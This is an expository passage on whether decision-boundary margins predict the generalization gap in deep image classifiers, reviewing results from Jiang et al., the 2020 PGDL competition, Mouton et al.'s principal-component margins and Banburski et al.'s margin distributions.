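
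### Estimating the distance to the boundary

The studies below estimate distances to the boundary with the linear approximation that Elsayed and co-authors introduced for training. It also works at hidden layers. Treat the layers up to the chosen one as a fixed feature extractor and the remaining layers as a classifier of those features. Let h be the representation of an example at the chosen layer, y the correct label and j the highest-scoring wrong label. The estimated distance is

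d = ( f(h)_y − f(h)_j ) / ‖∇f(h)_y − ∇f(h)_j‖,

where f(h) is the list of scores that the remaining layers compute from h, and the gradients are with respect to h. The numerator is the output margin m. If h is the input itself, d estimates the input margin.

In the earlier two-by-two example, the input (0, 1) produced the hidden values (4, 3) and the scores 8 and 3, a difference of 5. The gradient of this difference with respect to the hidden values is (2, −1), which has length 2.24, so the hidden-layer margin is 5/2.24 = 2.24. With respect to the input, the gradient is (10, 5), which has length 11.2, so the input margin is 5/11.2 = 0.45. Both margins are exact distances to the decision boundary because no ReLU switches off on the way there.

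Multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the network's scores and its input margin of 0.45 unchanged, but the hidden-layer margin grows to 22.4. Hidden-layer margins therefore need a normalizer. The usual one is the spread of the representations, which is the square root of the summed variances of the hidden coordinates over the training set. The spread also grows by a factor of 10, so the normalized margin does not change. Unlike a product of spectral norms, which reflects the worst possible input, the spread reflects how the layers act on actual images.

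### Predicting the gap from four layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues tested these normalized margins on 756 trained networks in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018). They measured the margins of correctly classified training images at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers. They summarized each layer's distribution with five numbers: the three quartiles and two "fences", which mark where outliers begin on either side. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the generalization gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

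The networks came in three pools. Within each pool, Jiang and colleagues varied the width, the strength of weight decay and the use of data augmentation. They also varied batch normalization and dropout in the convolutional networks, and the type of normalization and the learning rate in the 32-layer residual networks. For some of the convolutional networks, they corrupted 20% of the training labels.

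R² is the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of predictors. Held-out R² comes from fitting the regression on 90% of the pool and testing it on the rest, repeated ten times. Held-out R² is negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average gap.

| | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
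|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 216 | 216 | 324 |
| Test accuracy | 60–90.5% | 83–93.5% | 12–73% |
| Generalization gap | 1–35% | 6–13.5% | 1–75% |
| Adjusted R², all four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Held-out R², all four layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Adjusted R², no normalization | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Adjusted R², no logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Adjusted R², best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
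| Adjusted R², input only | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Adjusted R², spectrally normalized output margins | 0.73 | – | – |

An R² of 0.94 means the typical prediction error is √0.06, or about a quarter, of the spread of the gaps in the pool. For the spectrally normalized output margins of Bartlett and colleagues, the error is about half the spread. The hidden-layer method uses 20 numbers in that comparison, while the spectral method uses only five, but the hidden-layer method still reached an R² of 0.89 with the best four of its 20. Jiang and colleagues left the spectral method out for residual networks because it would have required a careful choice of reference matrices.

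The deepest of the four measured layers predicted the gap best for the convolutional networks but worst for the residual networks on CIFAR-100. For the residual networks on CIFAR-10, no single layer exceeded 0.44, while the four together gave 0.87.

### What a regression on similar networks can show

These results show that, within each pool, the margin distributions contain most of the information needed to predict the gap, but not that large margins cause small gaps or that the same formula would work on an unfamiliar network.

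Jiang and colleagues trained every convolutional configuration twice and every residual configuration three times, then held out a random tenth of the networks to test their regression. About 90% of the held-out convolutional networks, and about 99% of the held-out residual networks, shared a configuration with at least one network used to fit the regression. The test is therefore easier than it looks, because it mostly measures how well the regression predicts the gap for configurations already in the data used to fit it.

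Part of the variation in the gap also comes from differences in training accuracy. To get some small gaps, Jiang and colleagues used weight decay strong enough to lower the training accuracy. The gap cannot exceed the training accuracy, so a network that fits its training data badly must have a limited gap. Training accuracy can be checked without measuring margins, but none of the methods compared used it as a predictor.

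The coefficients are also hard to interpret. For the convolutional networks, the coefficient at the input is −1.60 for the median and +2.41 for the third quartile, so a larger third quartile predicts a larger gap if the other numbers stay fixed. Quartiles tend to rise and fall together, so the individual signs may mean little. The sum of a layer's coefficients shows how the predicted gap changes when all the layer's margins double. The predicted gap falls for the input and the last two of the three measured hidden layers, but rises for the first. The prediction therefore depends on the shape of the distributions and the contrast between layers, and larger margins do not always lower it.

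One set of coefficients also fit all 756 networks together, with a held-out R² of 0.93. This is encouraging because the pools differ in architecture and dataset, but the fit again included networks from every pool. Fitting on CIFAR-10 and predicting the gaps on CIFAR-100 would have been a harder test.

### The 2020 competition

The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition removed one of these problems. Its 550 networks all had a training accuracy of at least 99%, so training accuracy was almost no help in predicting generalization, and ranking networks by gap was nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy. The networks formed eight groups, called tasks, each with one dataset and one family of architectures. Entrants could develop their methods on four tasks, and the organizers scored them on the other four.

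Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, repeated Jiang and colleagues' regression on each task, fitting it on two thirds of the networks and testing it on the rest. With five numbers from each hidden layer, the average held-out R² was above 0.9 on three tasks, 0.69 on a fourth, and at most 0.24 on the other four, including two where it was negative. Adding the input layer on the smallest task gave an average R² of about −2,200, because the regression then had 20 coefficients to estimate from only 21 networks.

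Keeping only the third quartile and the upper fence of the margins at each hidden layer improved the predictions a lot. R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 on six tasks, but was only 0.38 and 0.30 on the other two. Mouton attributes the two low values to the narrow range of test accuracies on those tasks, 7 and 3 percentage points. Small differences between networks are harder to predict, but they matter when someone has to choose among several good networks.

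The competition required each entry to compute one number per network, without fitting a separate regression for each task. The organizers scored how well this number ranked the networks. To limit the effect of coincidences, they grouped networks that had the same values for two training settings, such as batch size and depth. Within the groups, they measured how much knowing the entry's ordering of two networks reduced the uncertainty about which had the larger generalization gap. The score is this reduction as a percentage, for the pair of settings that gives the lowest value.

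If both orders are equally likely, a method that orders 80% of the pairs correctly scores 28, and one that orders 60% correctly scores 3. A method that orders 80% of the pairs wrongly also scores 28, so the score does not show the direction of the relationship.

The table gives average scores for several methods, including some developed after the competition. Mixup here means averaging two training images of the same class.

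| Method | Four development tasks | Four held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering of hidden representations × accuracy on Mixup images (winner) | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Hidden-layer margins, Mixup representations | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Hidden-layer margins, augmented images | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Robustness to image changes (runner-up) | 39.0 | 10.2 |
| Output margins, k-variance normalizer | 21.5 | 6.5 |
| Hidden-layer margins, k-variance normalizer | 27.3 | 7.6 |
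| Accuracy under growing perturbations | 23.1 | 24.2 |
| Input margins along principal components | 29.3 | 27.0 |

All four methods based on hidden-layer or output margins, including the two that use the k-variance from the optimal-transport bound, lost more than half their score on the held-out tasks. Mouton also warns that the papers published after the competition do not say whether their methods were developed without the held-out tasks, so some of their scores may be too favourable.

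In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared many proposed predictors of generalization in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. According to Mouton, output margins normalized by weight norms generally predicted generalization poorly in that study. The same year, Dziugaite and co-authors argued that researchers should judge predictors by how robust they are across settings, because an average can hide failures in some settings.

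### Margins along the main directions of the data

The last method in the table comes from *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023). The paper starts from the observation that the nearest boundary point often differs from the original image in ways that no real image would. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. A network may be very sensitive to these pixels without making more errors on real digits.

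They therefore measured the distance to the boundary only along the first few principal components of the training images. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. If the rows of a matrix P are the chosen components, each of length 1, the estimated distance becomes

d = m / ‖P(∇f(x)_y − ∇f(x)_j)‖.

Measuring the input margin only along the directions in which the images vary most can change which of two networks has the larger margin. Suppose the images vary mostly along the first coordinate, and both networks have an output margin of 1. The gradient of the score difference is (3, 4) for network A and (4, 0) for network B. The ordinary input margin is 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. Along the first coordinate alone, A's margin rises to 0.33 because its sensitivity to the second coordinate no longer counts, while B's stays at 0.25.

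One linear step can miss the boundary, so Mouton and colleagues moved a quarter of the estimated distance, recomputed the gradients and repeated this until the distance settled, keeping every pixel within its allowed range. They chose the number of components by finding the bend in the curve of explained variance. This gave 3 to 8 components, although most of the images have 3,072 coordinates. They made these choices using only the development tasks. The calculation took one or two minutes per network.

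The next table gives Kendall's rank correlation between a network's average margin and its test accuracy. This is the share of pairs of networks in the same order on both measures minus the share in opposite orders, so 0 is no better than chance. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, and Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey images of clothing. The last four rows before the average are the held-out tasks.

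| Dataset | Networks | Test accuracy | Input | First hidden layer | All hidden layers | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 67–86% | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| SVHN | 54 | 70–95% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalization | 96 | 54–68% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 64 | 25–67% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
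| Oxford flowers | 96 | 58–74% | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Oxford pets | 48 | 45–52% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 90–94% | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84–93% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.66 means that about 83% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 62% for ordinary input margins and 75% for the first hidden layer. The lowest correlation for principal-component margins was 0.23, which was higher than the lowest for any other measure. Principal-component margins don't need a normalizer because all networks in a task receive the same images.

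Several checks support the explanation that the choice of directions matters. On CIFAR-10 and the flowers dataset, Mouton measured margins along ten components at a time. The first ten gave the best predictions. Later sets did much worse, and on CIFAR-10 some even gave negative correlations. Ten components chosen at random also did worse than the first ten. Adding more components gradually lowered the correlation to that of ordinary input margins.

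The nearest boundary point in any direction is usually indistinguishable from the original image, but boundary points along the main components are visibly different. Parts of CIFAR-10 images turn dark or change colour, and some Fashion-MNIST garments gain faint sleeves.

High variance is still only a proxy for usefulness. In the earlier watermark example, most of the variation comes from the watermark, so the first principal component would capture the watermark rather than the object.

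### Where margins fail

On CINIC-10 without batch normalization, the principal-component margins did worse than ordinary input margins. Using more components helped, but even with 270 the correlation never exceeded 0.40. Mouton and colleagues found no single training setting that explained the poor results on this task or the pets task. On both tasks, they still saw no networks with a large margin and low accuracy, or a small margin and high accuracy. They suggest that a larger margin of this kind may always help, although other factors also affect accuracy.

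The relationship between margin and accuracy can vary with network depth. On CIFAR-10, it was clear both among the networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the two groups followed different curves. A margin that indicates good accuracy at one depth may therefore indicate poor accuracy at another. The same pattern appeared more weakly on several other tasks.

The main difficulty with hidden-layer margins is choosing the layer. On CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer gave a correlation of 0.83 and the first gave 0.58. On CINIC-10 with batch normalization, the last gave 0.11 and the first gave 0.80. Nobody can identify the best layer without test labels, and the same is true of the thresholds that Zhu, Huang and Yao selected. The table's figures for the first hidden layer are favourable because Mouton and colleagues picked that layer after comparing the alternatives on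 all eight tasks.

Mouton also compared networks that differed in only one training setting. When only the weight decay differed, first-layer margins ranked the flower networks and the augmented CIFAR-10 networks perfectly, but they did no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST. When only the batch size differed, ordinary input margins ranked the augmented CIFAR-10 networks almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of −0.88, but ranked one group of CINIC-10 networks moderately well, with a correlation of 0.44. So one cannot say in general that margins account for one of these settings but not the other.

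Errors in the distance estimates explain little of this. Mouton compared the linear approximation with a repeated search for an actual boundary point. The approximation was accurate for examples close to the boundary but could be too large or too small for others. The search took about two weeks on one graphics processor. At best, it raised the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.26 for input margins and from 0.51 to 0.53 for the first hidden layer. The gain was larger for principal-component margins, from 0.58 to 0.66.

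The average margin over the training set can also mislead, because both harmful label errors and harmless outliers can lower it. Mouton trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after corrupting part of the training data in one of two ways. In some runs, 20% of the MNIST images had wrong labels. These labels reduced the margins of the correctly labelled images as well, and the networks made more errors on new data. In other runs, random noise replaced 20% of the images. The noise images had small margins, which lowered the average, but accuracy on new data hardly changed.

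In these experiments, average input margins and accuracy on new data both increased with width. But the normalized hidden-layer margins of the MNIST networks shrank with width, while the unnormalized ones levelled off. Dividing by the spread of the representations apparently caused this decline, so the normalizer does not make layers of different widths fully comparable.

All the networks in these ranking tests were image classifiers. Those in the competition had at most 12 convolutional layers and took images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. Success on such networks is weak evidence about large image models and even weaker evidence about language models, which have no fixed set of input directions corresponding to the principal components of small images.

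### The shape of the distribution

Banburski and colleagues studied the whole distribution of output margins, divided by a product of layer norms. They trained 100 networks to tell cars from birds in CIFAR-10, varying only the scale of the random starting weights. They sorted the margins of the 10,000 training images from smallest to largest and computed the area under the resulting curve.

This area is closely related to the ramp risk. If no margin is negative and we cap every margin at γ, the average capped margin is

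γ · (1 − ramp risk at γ).

Ranking networks by the capped area is therefore the same as ranking them by ramp risk. In a plot with a cutoff of γ = 0.1, Banburski and colleagues found that a larger area correlated with a lower test error. Networks with many margins close to the smallest had higher test errors on average.

The plots show averages over groups of networks, which hide most of the scatter between individual networks. The networks also differed only in the scale of their starting weights. Larger starting weights led to higher test error, so any quantity that changes steadily with that scale would have predicted the error well.

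Banburski and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. The margins were larger with true labels across the whole training set, and the lower end of the distribution had a different shape. When they divided the range of each network's 100 smallest margins into ten equal intervals, the lowest interval contained one image with true labels and 14 with random labels.

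If training drives all margins toward a common value, the curve of sorted margins should become flat. After 200 passes through the data, the curve for true labels was still far from flat, with a few very small margins, a similar number of very large ones and a flatter stretch between them. The flattening described earlier was visible only with both batch normalization and weight decay. Even then, margins flattened more for some classes than for others.

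Small margins seem to matter most late in training. Banburski and colleagues trained a network until it classified all 50,000 training images correctly, then continued training on only the 200 images with the smallest margins. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one image per update, test accuracy fell by only 0.2%, but with 200 images per update it fell by 18%. The network had already learned from the full dataset, so this does not mean that 200 images would have been enough from the start.

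Which images have the smallest margins varies between networks and changes during training. Two networks initialized at the same scale reached similar test errors, 3.5% and 4.7%, but shared only about 60% of their 200 smallest-margin images. Within a single run, only about 40% of the images that ended up with the smallest margins were already in that group when the training error first reached zero.
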